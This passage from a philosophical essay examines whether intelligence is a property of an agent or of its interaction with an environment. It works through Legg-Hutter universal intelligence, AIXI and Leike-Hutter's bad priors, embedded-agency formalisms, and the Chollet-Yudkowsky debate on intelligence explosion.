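Here $K(f)$, the *Kolmogorov complexity* of $f$, is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces $f$. Each extra bit halves the weight of $f$. No class of problems gets special treatment, but noise loses most of its weight, because the shortest program for a noisy function has to list its values one by one.

Everitt and colleagues proved that algorithms no longer all perform equally well under these weights if the set of options is large enough. For example, if one of a million boxes holds a prize, a program that puts the prize in the first box can be very short. Most boxes have no such short description, and specifying one of them takes about 20 bits, since $2^{20}$ is roughly a million. The prize is therefore more likely to be in some boxes than in others, and an algorithm can gain by opening the more likely ones first.

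The gain is limited. Everitt and colleagues also proved that, under any strategy, the expected number of boxes opened before finding the best one grows in proportion to the number of boxes. Prize problems are again the reason. Describing a single prize among a million boxes takes about 20 bits plus a fixed overhead, while describing a typical filling with 0s and 1s takes about a million bits. Prize problems are therefore simple and get substantial weight. An empty box gives no clue about which of the remaining boxes holds the prize, so if all positions are equally likely, every algorithm has to open about half the boxes on average.

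Everitt and colleagues warn against reading too much into this. The constant of proportionality can be tiny, on the order of $2^{-100}$ for an algorithm that takes 100 bits to describe, so real algorithms may still differ a lot. Still, they conclude that simplicity alone fails to capture what makes a problem easy to search. For the present question, the existence of a free lunch matters more than its size, because it shows that weighting problems by simplicity makes some algorithms better than others on average, without anyone having to list the problems that matter.

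### A score for every agent

Legg and Hutter had already used the same kind of weights in 2007 to define intelligence itself, for agents that act in an environment over time. Their measure, *universal intelligence*, is

$$\Upsilon(\pi)=\sum_{\mu\in E}2^{-K(\mu)}\,V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

- $\pi$ is the agent's policy, and $\Upsilon(\pi)$ (upsilon) is its score.
- $\mu$ is an environment, and $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer program can describe and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
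- $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is the total reward that the policy can expect in that environment, so it lies between 0 and 1.
- $K(\mu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. The program has to run on some particular universal computer, the *reference machine*.
- $2^{-K(\mu)}$ is the environment's weight. A 10-bit environment counts for 1/1,024 and a 20-bit environment for about a millionth.

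Legg and Hutter gave simple environments more weight because they thought a preference for simple explanations was part of intelligence. Most people asked what follows 2, 4, 6, 8 say 10. A fourth-degree polynomial also fits the four numbers and gives 58 as the next, but that answer would be marked wrong on an IQ test. With these weights, agents that look for simple explanations first will do better on average.

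Averaging is meant to remove luck. In one of their examples, a questioner lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to them one at a time and asks "Yes or no?" A player who says yes gets the note. By the thirteenth note any sensible player has learned to say yes, but this time the questioner shoots a player who says yes. Someone too dim to have noticed the pattern might say no and survive, but this success without intelligence adds little to a sum over many environments. McCarthy had excluded luck by counting only the computational part of an agent's ability, and Legg and Hutter tried to get a similar result without looking inside the agent.

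Deep Blue scores very low because it does well only at chess, which is one fairly complex environment among infinitely many. A crude learner that keeps a table of which actions have brought reward, and usually repeats the best one, scores higher because it can exploit regularities in many simple environments. Legg and Hutter were less sure about people, but thought they might not score very high compared with some learning algorithms, since much of the brain specialises in handling signals from human sense organs.

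In one sense this makes intelligence a property of the agent, because once the reference machine is fixed, the score depends only on the agent's policy. But intelligence is then a property of the agent's behaviour, which isn't quite what McCarthy wanted. Legg and Hutter accept that an impossibly large table of ready-made answers would count as highly intelligent if it performed well enough.

Because the score is a weighted sum, it equals the reward the agent would expect in one composite environment, where a lottery with weights $2^{-K(\mu)}$ picks the world at the start and the agent isn't told which one it got. Averaging therefore merges all the environments into a single one, whose make-up depends on the reference machine, rather than removing the environment from the measure.

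Legg and Hutter answered the no-free-lunch objection by pointing out that the theorem assumes uniform weights and theirs aren't uniform. When the weights are uniform enough, interacting agents do all score the same. In *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence* (2009), Hibbard considered environments that have finitely many states and never return to an earlier one. If all such environments of the same size get equal weight, every agent's score is the average of the available rewards. Hibbard thought the ban on repeated states was less artificial than it sounds, because the second law of thermodynamics keeps the physical world from repeating itself exactly. People cope because new situations resemble old ones, and a useful measure has to favour environments in which such resemblances are informative.

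He also doubted that the formula should favour simple environments. Preferring short programs makes sense when the programs are answers, as in the number sequence, but in the formula they are questions. Longer programs are harder questions, so perhaps they should count for more. Legg and Hutter's paper contains a partial answer, which is that complexity is not the same as difficulty. An extremely complex environment can still give the full reward whatever the agent does.

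### The agent with the highest score

AIXI is Hutter's name for the agent that maximises this measure. It begins by treating every computable environment as a hypothesis, with weight $2^{-K(\mu)}$. After each observation, it reweights the hypotheses by how well they predicted what happened. It then calculates the expected reward of every possible course of action across all the hypotheses, takes the first step of the best course, and starts again. No computer can run AIXI, because no program can calculate $K$ for every environment.

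*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) explains that AIXI is optimal only in the sense that no other agent has a higher expected reward on the weighted average over environments. Other agents can still do better in particular environments. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2015) notes that agents that start out knowing a good deal about Earth will do better than AIXI there. He writes that nobody should want to ride in a car driven by AIXI, although Google's driving software would do worse than AIXI at most other things. An interactionist could cite this as a strong illustration of the relativity claim, because the most intelligent agent by this measure does worse than a specialist in the environment we actually live in. An internalist would reply that the specialist starts with more knowledge, which isn't the same as being more intelligent.

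### Rigging the reference machine

The weights depend on the reference machine, because a program that is short on one computer may be long on another. Any universal computer can simulate any other using a translation program of some fixed length, say $c$ bits, so switching machines changes $K$ by at most about $c$. A change of $c$ bits, which mathematicians usually treat as harmless, can multiply a weight by $2^c$. In the two-maze example, the ranking flips once one maze has more than five times the weight of the other, so three bits would be enough. Legg and Hutter admitted that a new reference machine can change the order of agents, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents and reasonably simple machines.

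Hibbard proved that without some restriction on the machine, the effect can be as large as anyone likes. For any environment, such as chess, one can build a reference machine on which the one-bit program "1" produces that environment. Programs that start with between one and ten 0s followed by a 1 run forever without producing anything. If a program starts with eleven 0s, the machine drops them and runs the rest as an ordinary computer would. This machine is still universal, since it can run every ordinary program with eleven extra bits added. But chess has a weight of 1/2, and all other environments together have less than 1/1,000. Every agent's score is therefore within a thousandth of half its chess result, which puts Deep Blue close to the top.

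Six years later, *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) extended the attack to AIXI, which Hutter himself had invented. The paper relies mainly on the fact that a mixture which keeps even a small share of the ordinary weights still gives every computable environment some weight, and so still qualifies as universal. An adversary can therefore keep a tiny share of the ordinary weights and put the rest of the weight on any environment.

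Remark 12 of their paper is the simplest case. In a certain environment, the agent's first action decides everything. Action α leads to "heaven", where the reward is 1 forever, and action β leads to "hell", where it is 0 forever. Give this environment a weight of 0.999 and share out the remaining 0.001 in the ordinary way. Write $V$ for a policy's ordinary score, which always lies strictly between 0 and 1. Its new score is

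$$0.999\times 1+0.001\,V>0.999\qquad\text{if it starts with α}$$

$$0.999\times 0+0.001\,V<0.001\qquad\text{if it starts with β}$$

No policy scores from 0.001 to 0.999. A policy that starts with α scores more than 0.999 however badly it acts afterwards, and one that starts with β scores less than 0.001 however well it acts afterwards. (Leike and Hutter assume that policies are deterministic. One that tossed a coin for its first action would score about a half.) The score still satisfies the definition of universal intelligence, but in effect it measures only the agent's first action, which the agent chose before it had observed anything.

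The *indifference prior* makes every policy equally good. Suppose an agent has two actions, 0 and 1, and only its first $m$ steps count. Leike and Hutter construct a machine on which every program begins with $m$ arbitrary bits, one for each step. If the bit for a step is 1, the machine swaps the agent's action for the other one before passing it to the environment. All patterns of swaps have equal weight, so the environment is as likely to receive a 0 as a 1 at every step whatever the agent does, and the agent's choices don't affect its expected reward. Every policy therefore gets the maximum score, much as all search algorithms perform equally well when all problems are equally likely.

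The *dogmatic prior* can make AIXI follow almost any policy. It is built from a computable policy, called the dogma, and an environment that enforces it. This environment behaves like the ordinary mixture of all environments as long as the agent obeys the dogma, but sends the agent to hell the first time it disobeys. Leike and Hutter give this environment a weight of 1/2 and the ordinary mixture a weight of $\varepsilon/2$, where $\varepsilon$ is a small number.

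With $\varepsilon=0.01$, the agent gives the threat a probability of $1/1.01$, about 0.99, and the ordinary mixture about 0.0099. These probabilities don't change while the agent obeys, because both hypotheses then predict the same observations. If it disobeys, it expects no reward under the threat and at most 1 under the ordinary mixture, so at most 0.0099 overall. If it obeys, it expects whatever following the dogma earns in the ordinary mixture. As long as that is more than 0.01, obedience is the only optimal action, so the agent never tries disobeying, which is the only way it could find out that the threat is empty.

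As a result, AIXI can do worse than chance. Suppose the task is to predict a sequence of bits, with a reward of 1 for each correct prediction, and the dogma is a rule that gets only every third bit right. AIXI will follow the rule and be right a third of the time, whereas guessing by coin toss would be right about half the time.

Leike and Hutter draw three conclusions about the intelligence measure. If the measure is fixed and an adversary picks AIXI's prior, AIXI's score can come arbitrarily close to the lowest possible, because the adversary can choose a terrible policy as the dogma. AIXI can also score badly if its prior is fixed and the adversary picks the measure. A measure that puts nearly all its weight on an environment where AIXI's first action leads to hell, and any other first action to heaven, gives AIXI almost 0 and some other policies almost 1. Finally, for any computable policy,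 including one that does nothing, some measure gives it nearly the top score.

Before 2015 a defender of AIXI could have used a weaker standard that needs no weights. A policy is *Pareto optimal* if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Hutter had proved that AIXI meets this standard, but Leike and Hutter then proved that every policy does. If a rival does better than some policy in one environment, there must be a point where the two first choose different actions after the same history. Some computable environment reproduces that history, then gives a reward of 1 forever if the agent takes the policy's action and 0 forever if it takes any other. The rival does worse in that environment, so it can't do at least as well as the policy in every environment.

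This means that no agent outranks another under every weighting of the computable environments. The no-free-lunch theorem had already ruled out such dominance among search algorithms. Leike and Hutter call Legg-Hutter intelligence "entirely subjective" and AIXI a "relative theory" of intelligence. Michael Timothy Bennett later used this verdict in his case against locating intelligence in software.

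The theorems prove less than those phrases suggest. They show that some reference machine reverses any given ranking, but not that two sensible choices of machine would rank a person and a thermostat differently. They also don't support the claim that intelligence belongs to the interaction rather than the agent, because every score in the paper belongs to a policy, and changing the measure changes only how that policy is scored.

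### What an internalist can say

The simplest reply is that nobody would choose such machines, so they don't discredit measuring intelligence this way. Leike and Hutter agree that theirs are unnatural. Every program on the machine behind the indifference prior is longer than the agent's lifetime, and the result no longer holds if the agent lives longer than the machine was built for.

But someone has to define what makes a machine unbiased. Leike and Hutter describe an attempt by Markus Müller, who imagined universal machines simulating one another at random, with easy simulations more likely than hard ones, and looked for the machines that would turn up most often in the long run. He found no stable long-run pattern. Legg and Hutter suggested limiting the number of states and symbols in the machine. Hibbard preferred an ordinary programming language with built-in arithmetic, because numbers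 describe the physical world well and a language that handles them easily would give more weight to environments like ours. This may be the most sensible of the three proposals, but it bases the weights on the world we live in, which means giving up on a measure that is independent of any environment.

Another way to limit the bias is to require short translation programs in both directions between the chosen machine and some trusted one. A machine that assigns a one-bit program to a complicated, peculiar environment would fail this test, because the trusted machine would need a long program to imitate it. The requirement excludes some of the bad cases, such as the indifference machine, which needs $m$ extra bits to run the trusted machine, one for each step of the agent's life.

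Such a limit works much less well against dogma. By Leike and Hutter's figures, running the trusted machine on the dogmatic one takes only $-\log_2\varepsilon$ extra bits, rounded up, which is 7 for $\varepsilon=0.01$. The number of extra bits needed in the other direction depends mainly on the lengths of the programs for the trusted machine, the dogma and $\varepsilon$. A dogma such as "do nothing" needs only a very short program, so a limit strict enough to exclude it might also exclude many harmless machines. The trusted machine must also be chosen, so the problem of choosing a machine remains.

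The best internalist reply is that a bad prior does little harm if experience eventually corrects it. In some settings, experience provably does. Leike and Hutter mention environments that satisfy the Markov assumption and are also *ergodic*, which means that the agent can always get back to where it was, so no mistake is permanent. If an agent considers only environments of this kind, and looks further and further ahead as it ages, its expected reward converges to the best possible, whatever prior it began with. An agent can therefore have this property regardless of the reference machine.

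The result depends heavily on the restriction, though. The agent has to rule out hell before it starts, even if the actual world has no traps, because an AIXI that gives the threat enough weight will still obey it. Real environments do contain traps, as the man with the banknotes shows, and an agent that had ruled them out would walk into one. The result also concerns the limit of infinite experience, so two agents that both converge can differ enormously over any finite lifetime. Finally, requiring that agents face only ergodic environments still involves choosing a set of environments.

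Some agents do better by exploring more than AIXI would. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, proves such a result for *Thompson sampling*, in which the agent repeatedly picks a hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs and acts for a while as if it were true. This agent sometimes acts on the hypothesis that the dogma is false, and so finds out whether it is. In any environment the agent considers possible, its expected reward approaches that of the best policy. Leike calls this an objective guarantee, and it does still hold if the prior changes.

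But the guarantee compares the agent with the best that anyone could do from its current position. An agent that has fallen into a pit where nothing can earn a reward therefore counts as doing as well as possible. Leike and Hutter had raised this objection in 2015 about an earlier agent with a weaker guarantee. They added that such an agent has to explore by taking actions that, by its own estimate, are very likely to lose reward or be dangerous. Leike's thesis proves a stronger result, that the total reward lost grows more slowly than time, but only for environments that allow recovery from mistakes.

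Most of these difficulties don't arise in pure prediction. An agent that uses the universal distribution only to forecast a computable sequence of bits makes a limited number of mistakes, and changing the reference machine changes that limit only by a constant. The agent's predictions don't affect the sequence, so it still sees the evidence against a bad prior. AIXI's errors can last because its actions affect what it observes. An internalist could reasonably conclude that intelligence, in the narrow sense of learning from given data, is close to being a property of the agent, and that the difficulties begin when the agent has to act.

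### The measure in 2026

Legg and Hutter's measure is still used despite these results, but more loosely. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein and colleagues, including Legg and Hutter, uses it to give "formal grounding" to the idea of a continuum of machine intelligence, with AIXI at the far end. They call their use of the score "not literal" and concede that the choice of universal machine, which theorists often dismiss as irrelevant in the limit, may matter in practice. To address this, they suggest training a predictor on as much data from interesting sources as possible. Like Hibbard's programming language, this takes the weights from our world.

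They also consider restricting the measure to tasks of current and future human interest. A hard restriction would invalidate many of AIXI's optimality guarantees, so they would rather adjust the probabilities.

Genewein and colleagues base their working definitions on human performance. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means roughly the level of a median human on most cognitive tasks, and artificial superintelligence (ASI) means outperforming large groups of experts at virtually everything. Unlike the formula, this human standard keeps moving, because people can do more with better technology and better textbooks. Genewein and colleagues deal with this by fixing the surroundings. Their minimum standard for superintelligence is tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on a single problem for ten years, with the technology and cultural resources of 2010.

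## Agents computed by their own environment, from 2012

Legg and Hutter's measure scores an agent across every computable world, but nothing in those worlds can change the agent's program. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) repeat a common comparison of AIXI to a person playing a video game. The player may do badly, but nothing in the game can directly alter the player's brain.

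The environment runs a real agent's computations, because the agent's brain or computer is a physical part of that environment. The environment also limits the agent's time and memory, and it can change the agent itself. In *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, Orseau and Ring (2012) proposed what they call the first formal measure of intelligence for such agents.

The missing constraints change which agents do well. AIXI would never act, because its calculations never finish. In related work that Hibbard describes, Orseau and Ring built an environment that rewrites the agent's memory so that every agent with a deterministic policy gets no reward. An agent that picks at random among ten actions gets an expected reward of 1/10.

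An agent's computing power can also depend on its past success. In the game of matching pennies, one player wins if two coins show the same side and the other wins if they differ. Hibbard ran pairs of programs that predicted each other's choices from tables of past play. The tables started at equal length, and each program's tables grew when it won and shrank when it lost. Over a wide range of settings, one program eventually took all the resources and the other never recovered. The programs' final capacities therefore largely reflected the history of the contest.

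An agent can be more or less embedded in its environment. *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (2025) points out that simulated agents typically have many features that nothing in the simulated world can alter, such as their senses and basic actions. An agent that has to find some resource to keep its eyesight sharp would be an intermediate case.

### Moving the agent inside

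Orseau and Ring start from Legg's measure, in which the agent is outside the environment and has unlimited time. They combine it with *bounded optimality*, which the computer scientist Stuart Russell defined in 1995. Russell's definition specifies a computer and gives the agent's program a short time to run at each step, such as a hundredth of a second. If the program hasn't chosen an action in that time, the computer sends a default one. The best agent is the program that does best on that computer. In the combined version, the program also outputs the program that will run at the next step, so the agent can rewrite itself, but nothing else can rewrite it.

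The next version, the *space-embedded agent*, keeps its program and memory in the environment's storage. The agent only proposes its next program, and the environment writes the actual one. The environment can also write observations straight into the agent's memory, so separate channels for actions and observations are unnecessary. It can also discriminate between agents. For every agent, there is an environment that never rewards that agent and always rewards every other, so no agent can match all the others in every environment, even in the long run. A separate, infinitely fast machine still performs the agent's computation.

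In the last version, the *space-time-embedded agent*, the environment does the thinking too. Nobody has to set a time limit, because the environment determines how much computation the agent gets. Actions and observations disappear from the mathematics, leaving a sequence of agent states $\pi_1,\pi_2,\pi_3,\ldots$ The best agent is

$$\pi^*=\arg\max_{\pi_1\in\Pi^{\tilde l}}V(\pi_1)$$

$$V(\pi_{<t})=\sum_{\pi_t\in\Pi}\rho(\pi_t\mid\pi_{<t})\big[\gamma_t\,u(\pi_{1:t})+V(\pi_{1:t})\big]$$

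- $\pi_1$ is the initial program, and $\Pi^{\tilde l}$ is the set of programs of at most $\tilde l$ bits.
- $\rho(\pi_t\mid\pi_{<t})$ is the probability that the environment turns the agent into $\pi_t$, given everything the agent has been so far.
- $u$ is the utility, a number from 0 to 1 that says how good the history is at that step.
- $\gamma_t$ is the weight of step $t$. The weights add up to 1, which keeps the total finite.

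The second line refers to itself, which makes it look harder than it is. Leuenberger (2014), in *Applications of Algorithmic Probability to the Philosophy of Mind*, writes essentially the same quantity as $E_\rho[\sum_t\gamma_t u(\pi_t)]$, the expected total of the weighted utilities. (He lets the utility depend only on the agent's current state.)

### What remains of the agent

The only choice in this formula is $\pi_1$, an initial program of bounded length that someone writes and places in the environment. The environment computes everything after that. The length limit doesn't apply after the first step, so the agent may grow.

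Orseau and Ring illustrate this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to the states of their neighbours. The initial program is a square patch of cells. Some of its cells form a pattern called the agent's "heart", and the utility is 1 while that pattern survives and 0 afterwards. Small moving patterns called gliders may come in from outside and destroy the heart. The best patch is the one whose heart lasts longest on average. With enough cells, it might have to detect and dodge gliders.

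Some invented numbers show how the score works. Suppose that a bare heart always survives in a quiet world but has only a 50% chance of surviving each step in a world with gliders. A shielded heart has a 90% chance per step in both worlds, because the shield stops gliders but sometimes damages the heart itself. If the steps after the first have weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, a heart that survives each step with probability $p$ scores

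$$\frac{p}{2}+\frac{p^2}{4}+\frac{p^3}{8}+\dots=\frac{p}{2-p}$$

The shielded heart therefore scores 0.82 in either world, while the bare heart scores 1 in the quiet world and 0.33 in the world with gliders. If $\rho$ assigns the world with gliders a probability of $q$, the bare heart averages $1-\tfrac{2}{3}q$, which is higher than the shielded heart's score when $q$ is below 3/11, or about 27%. As with the two mazes, the ranking depends on how likely each world is.

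The formula also leaves it unclear what the agent is after the first step. Orseau and Ring write that the boundary between agent and environment "may quickly blur or disappear". The heart may drift away from its original cells. They suggest reading the later $\pi_t$ as a view of whatever part of the environment the utility function uses, which could be all of it. The agent also doesn't need to represent its utility function anywhere. In their view, only the programmers who wrote the initial program make a genuine choice, and they too are part of the environment.

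This is the closest any formal measure has come to the bearer claim, but it still assigns its score to something quite small, the initial program. $V(\pi_1)$ ranks initial programs against the same $\rho$. An internalist could say that the initial program is the agent and that the rest of the formula describes what happens to it. But the score also depends on $\rho$, so the internalist can't determine it from the program alone.

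### The choices left outside

Someone has to supply $\rho$, $u$, the weights and the length limit before the formula can rank anything. Orseau and Ring suggest that $\rho$ could be a universal distribution, adjusted for what people know about the world, but this would again depend on a reference machine. They also allow $\rho$ to be an accurate model of the real world, which would avoid that problem, but they admit that "we greatly lack insight into ρ".

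The choice of utility matters at least as much. Orseau and Ring mention that $u$ could reward the number of live cells in the whole grid. The best initial patch might then be one that sets off endless growth and destroys itself in the process. It would be odd to call that patch more intelligent than one that avoids gliders for a thousand steps. The formula measures how much an initial program contributes to an outcome someone else chose, which it can do without being intelligent.

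The length limit is easier to defend, since it represents how many bits programmers are willing to write. Without it, the best program might be infinitely long. But the limit also affects which program is best. If a shield takes more cells than the limit allows, the bare heart is the best program even in a world full of gliders.

Hibbard considers the framework elegant because it can express any way of embedding an agent, but objects that it gives no method for calculating $\rho$. Wyeth and Hutter grant that the framework's most extreme version seems to capture every problem of embeddedness, but they doubt that a theory of intelligence with so few assumptions is useful. I think they are right, because a formula that applies equally well to a planner, a crystal and a self-destructing patch of cells needs a further condition to pick out the intelligent ones, as Beer's equations also did.

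### Embedded, like a heart

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) made the problem widely known among AI safety researchers. It contrasts Alexei, who plays a video game, with Emmy, who lives inside the world she is trying to change. Three of the differences between them are relevant to where intelligence lies.

Emmy is smaller than her world, so she can't hold a complete and accurate model of it. AIXI avoids this problem only by being far larger than anything it has to learn about. *Embedded World-Models*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, treats this as a defect in using AIXI to define intelligence. Emmy also has no fixed channels for input and output. If the world contains an exact copy of her, she may count herself as controlling one body or two, depending on where she draws the boundary around herself. Because she is made of the same kind of parts as everything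 else, she can change herself, and other things can change her.

Emmy's being embedded in her world doesn't imply that her intelligence belongs to her and the world together. A human heart is smaller than the body around it, is made of the same kinds of material, and has no sharp edge where it joins the great vessels. Nerves and hormones change its rate, disease changes its structure, and it soon fails without a blood supply. Yet it has its own mass and wall thickness and generates its own rhythm, and surgeons can move it to another body. Embedding concerns what a thing is made of and what can act on it, which doesn't settle which of its properties are relations to something else.

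Some of a heart's properties are relational. A heart on a laboratory bench can beat, but it can't circulate anyone's blood. The fact that a heart is normally embedded in a body doesn't settle the question the two sides started with, which is whether intelligence is more like beating or more like circulating blood.

A better argument for the bearer claim is that if nothing separates Emmy from her surroundings, there is no smaller thing for her intelligence to belong to. But the formula allows the boundary to vanish without requiring it to, and a boundary can be blurred without being absent, as the heart shows. Orseau and Ring themselves observe that our universe allows intelligent patterns to persist for a long time, "partly thanks to our protective skulls". Where a skull or a computer case keeps out most outside influences, one can at least ask what the machinery inside would do in a different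 environment.

### Agents that predict themselves

MIRI's *New report* (2015) names two problems for realistic world models, one of which is that an agent inside its world has to infer a universe that contains and computes it. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) offer a solution for idealised agents in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*. Their agent considers hypotheses about whole universes, rather than only about the environment as AIXI does, and each universe generates the agent's actions as well as its observations. The agent therefore predicts its own actions, and updates its beliefs after each action as well as each observation.

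This matters most when an agent interacts with others that resemble it. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, two copies of a program each choose whether to cooperate. Both get 3 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and leaves the other with 0. Each copy gets more by defecting, whatever the other does, so defecting is the rational choice in standard game theory. But suppose an agent treats its own choice as evidence about its copy's, and thinks the two will match with probability $s$. It then expects $3s$ from cooperating and $s+5(1-s)$ from defecting, so it cooperates when $s$ is above 5/7. Two such agents get 3 each instead of 1.

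Meulemans and colleagues also prove that a preference for short programs always produces some link between an agent's beliefs about itself and its beliefs about its environment, whichever reference machine is used. If an agent's program is 1,000 bits long and the environment contains another agent running the same program, describing the two programs separately takes 2,000 bits. Describing them together takes little more than 1,000, because the second can be described as a copy of the first. The preference for short programs therefore makes this universe far more probable than it would be if the agent's program and the environment were independent.

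The same decision rule earns 3 against a copy and may earn 0 against a different agent that it mistakes for a copy, which supports the interactionist's dependence claim. The relativity claim also holds for embedded agents. The link always exists, but its strength in a particular universe depends on the reference machine. Dogma may become an even worse problem. Meulemans and colleagues point out that an embedded agent can treat its own deviation from its usual policy as evidence that it lives in a bad universe.

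But the paper supports the bearer claim less than its language of universes suggests. Meulemans and colleagues still split each universe into two conditional probabilities, one for the next action (the agent part) and one for the next observation (the environment part). Actions and observations still alternate through fixed channels. The model of the universe also belongs to the agent. An agent's belief that it is part of the world is a fact about its beliefs, so an internalist can count it among the things that make the agent intelligent.

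Predicting the agent's own actions can also make simple rules harder to learn. Wyeth and Hutter consider an environment in which the reward equals the action, 0 or 1. Ordinary AIXI can learn this rule whatever actions it takes. A version that predicts actions and rewards as a single stream may never learn it if an adversary picks the actions. Wyeth and Hutter don't know whether the agent would ever choose such actions itself. A standard rescaling of the probabilities fixes the problem in deterministic environments.

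The agents in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* are embedded only in an idealised sense. No computer can run them, and they must all consult the same *oracle*, an imaginary device that answers questions no program can, to predict one another consistently. Meulemans and colleagues leave open how such an agent could safely modify itself, though this question was one of the reasons for modelling agents as part of their environments.

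### Capacity and interactivity

The other paper supports internalism more, despite its vocabulary. In *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) treat the agent as a small machine simulated by its environment, much as a patch of cells in the Game of Life can work as a machine. The machine has input cells, output cells and an internal state. They prove that if everything that can affect the internal state over some number of steps comes through the input cells, the machine is equivalent to an ordinary agent with a memory in an environment it can only partly observe.

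An agent computed entirely by its environment can therefore still fit the standard agent-environment loop. The result requires a boundary between the agent and the rest of the environment. If the agent is a fixed patch of cells, a glider that wrecks it also arrives through its inputs, so the damage counts as an observation. An agent that drifts across the grid, as Orseau and Ring's heart may, would need a boundary that moves with it.

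Lewandowski and colleagues then prove that the agent's internal states limit what it can do. An agent whose memory is ten on-off cells has $2^{10}=1{,}024$ possible states. If its input never changes, it must return to an earlier state within 1,024 steps and repeat itself from then on. It can follow a longer cycle only if the environment varies its input.

They define an agent's *interactivity* as

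$$I=K(\text{future})-K(\text{future}\mid\text{past})$$

Here "future" and "past" are stretches of the agent's behaviour, including what it observes, and $K$ is again the length of the shortest program that produces them. An agent that always does the same thing scores about zero because its future is simple. An agent that acts at random also scores about zero, because its past doesn't help to predict its future. A high score requires behaviour that is complicated but predictable from the agent's past. Lewandowski and colleagues prove that the highest possible interactivity rises with the agent's capacity, and lies between some fraction of that capacity and about the capacity itself.

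The upper limit relies on the assumption that an agent can't generate behaviour more complicated than itself. That seems safe only when the agent produces all of its own experience. If an environment sends the same random-looking string of 1,000 bits over and over, and an agent copies each bit back, the next 1,000 rounds take about 1,000 bits to describe from scratch and almost none given the past. Interactivity is therefore close to 1,000, even though the agent has hardly any memory. The agent's score comes from the complexity of its environment, just as the complexity of the ant's path comes from the beach in Simon's example.

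Lewandowski and colleagues' experiments avoid this problem by having no external environment. A network produces a series of actions and observes only those actions, while a second, simpler network keeps learning to predict them. The first network is trained to produce actions that the second can predict only if it keeps learning. Under this objective, an agent that stops learning does worse than it could, however large it is. Networks with only linear layers sustained their interactivity, and deeper ones did much better, but the interactivity of the usual nonlinear networks collapsed.

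This is about as pure a test as an internalist could want, because the differences between these networks can't come from their surroundings. But whether it tests intelligence is less clear. Lewandowski and colleagues call it a speculative thesis that interactivity is linked to the capacity to adapt, and the successful networks' actions looked like a slowly changing wave.

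## Whether a better brain is enough, 2017 to 2019

The statistician I. J. Good proposed that a sufficiently advanced machine could build a smarter version of itself, which could build a smarter one still, until machines far exceeded human intelligence. This process is called an *intelligence explosion*. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, by the MIRI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, identifies the key issue as the returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much ability a machine gains by using its existing ability to improve itself. If intelligence depends heavily on an agent's surroundings, improving the agent's optimising kernel may make it only a little more intelligent.

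François Chollet, the creator of the deep-learning library Keras, made that case in a 2017 essay, *The impossibility of intelligence explosion* (also known as *The implausibility of intelligence explosion*). Yudkowsky quoted and answered it passage by passage in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). Both men accepted that problem-solving depends on the environment. Yudkowsky wrote that he knew of no major technical writer on the subject who thought otherwise.

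### Specialised brains

Chollet objected to picturing intelligence as a "brain in jar" that engineers could improve without limit regardless of its situation. He argued that humans are specialised in being human, just as octopuses are specialised in being octopuses. He cited the no-free-lunch theorem as proof that no intelligence is general.

Yudkowsky replied that some problems are more general than others in our universe. Humans can walk on the Moon and octopuses can't, and human reasoning still works there because the Moon shares many regularities with the Earth. He illustrated degrees of generality with ways of predicting coin tosses. One predictor always gives heads a 73% chance. Another uses *Laplace's rule of succession*, which starts by treating every possible bias of the coin as equally likely and, after $M$ heads and $N$ tails, gives heads a probability of $(M+1)/(M+N+2)$. After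 four heads and no tails, it gives tails a probability of 1/6. A person can also notice repeating patterns in the tosses, which Laplace's rule can't detect.

Suppose that each predictor names whichever side it thinks likelier, and guesses at random when the two are equally likely. In the long run, it is right this often:

| | Coin with 73% heads | Coin with 7% heads | HTTHTT… | HTHTHT… |
|---|---|---|---|---|
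| Fixed 73% rule | 73% | 7% | 33% | 50% |
| Laplace's rule | 73% | 93% | 67% | 25% |
| Pattern-spotter | 73% | 93% | 100% | 100% |

Laplace's rule does almost as well as the fixed rule on the coin that suits the fixed rule, and much better on the other coin. It still loses on the alternating sequence, where each tail arrives just after heads have taken the lead, so which of these two rules is better depends on the mix of sequences. The pattern-spotter does at least as well as the others in every column, and a sequence could beat it only by setting up patterns and then breaking them. Yudkowsky answers that our world rarely does that. Like Hibbard, he takes his weights from the actual world, so he hasn't refuted the relativity claim, but he has made it matter less to anyone who only wants to compare agents in this world.

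Chollet also imagined putting a newborn human brain into an octopus's body. He doubted that it would last more than a few days, because a human brain is built for hands that grab and eyes on a moving head. He concluded that intelligence can grow only if mind, senses and environment develop together. He compared improving the brain alone to speeding up a factory's conveyor belt, which doesn't by itself increase output.

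Yudkowsky thought that how well a brain could relearn was an empirical question. The part of the brain that controls movement might be as rigid as the fixed 73% rule. Or it might resemble Laplace's rule after 72 heads and 26 tails, which also starts at 73% but changes its estimate with new flips. People do learn to drive cars and fly planes. He also asked why it would matter if an AI needed three days to master an octopus's body. I think this is right as far as it goes. The octopus shows that a brain needs some experience with its body, but not that it needs enough to slow a machine down much.

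### Culture and its tools

Chollet argued that most human ability lies outside the brain. He wrote that children who grow up in the wild never acquire language, and that a smart person raised in the jungle "is but a hairless ape". Our problem-solving abilities are mainly in "our external, collective tools", such as books, computers and mathematics, and each brain is a module in a much larger cognitive system. This is close to the bearer claim. He added that people with exceptional IQs don't have exceptional power over the world, as they would if brains were the limiting factor.

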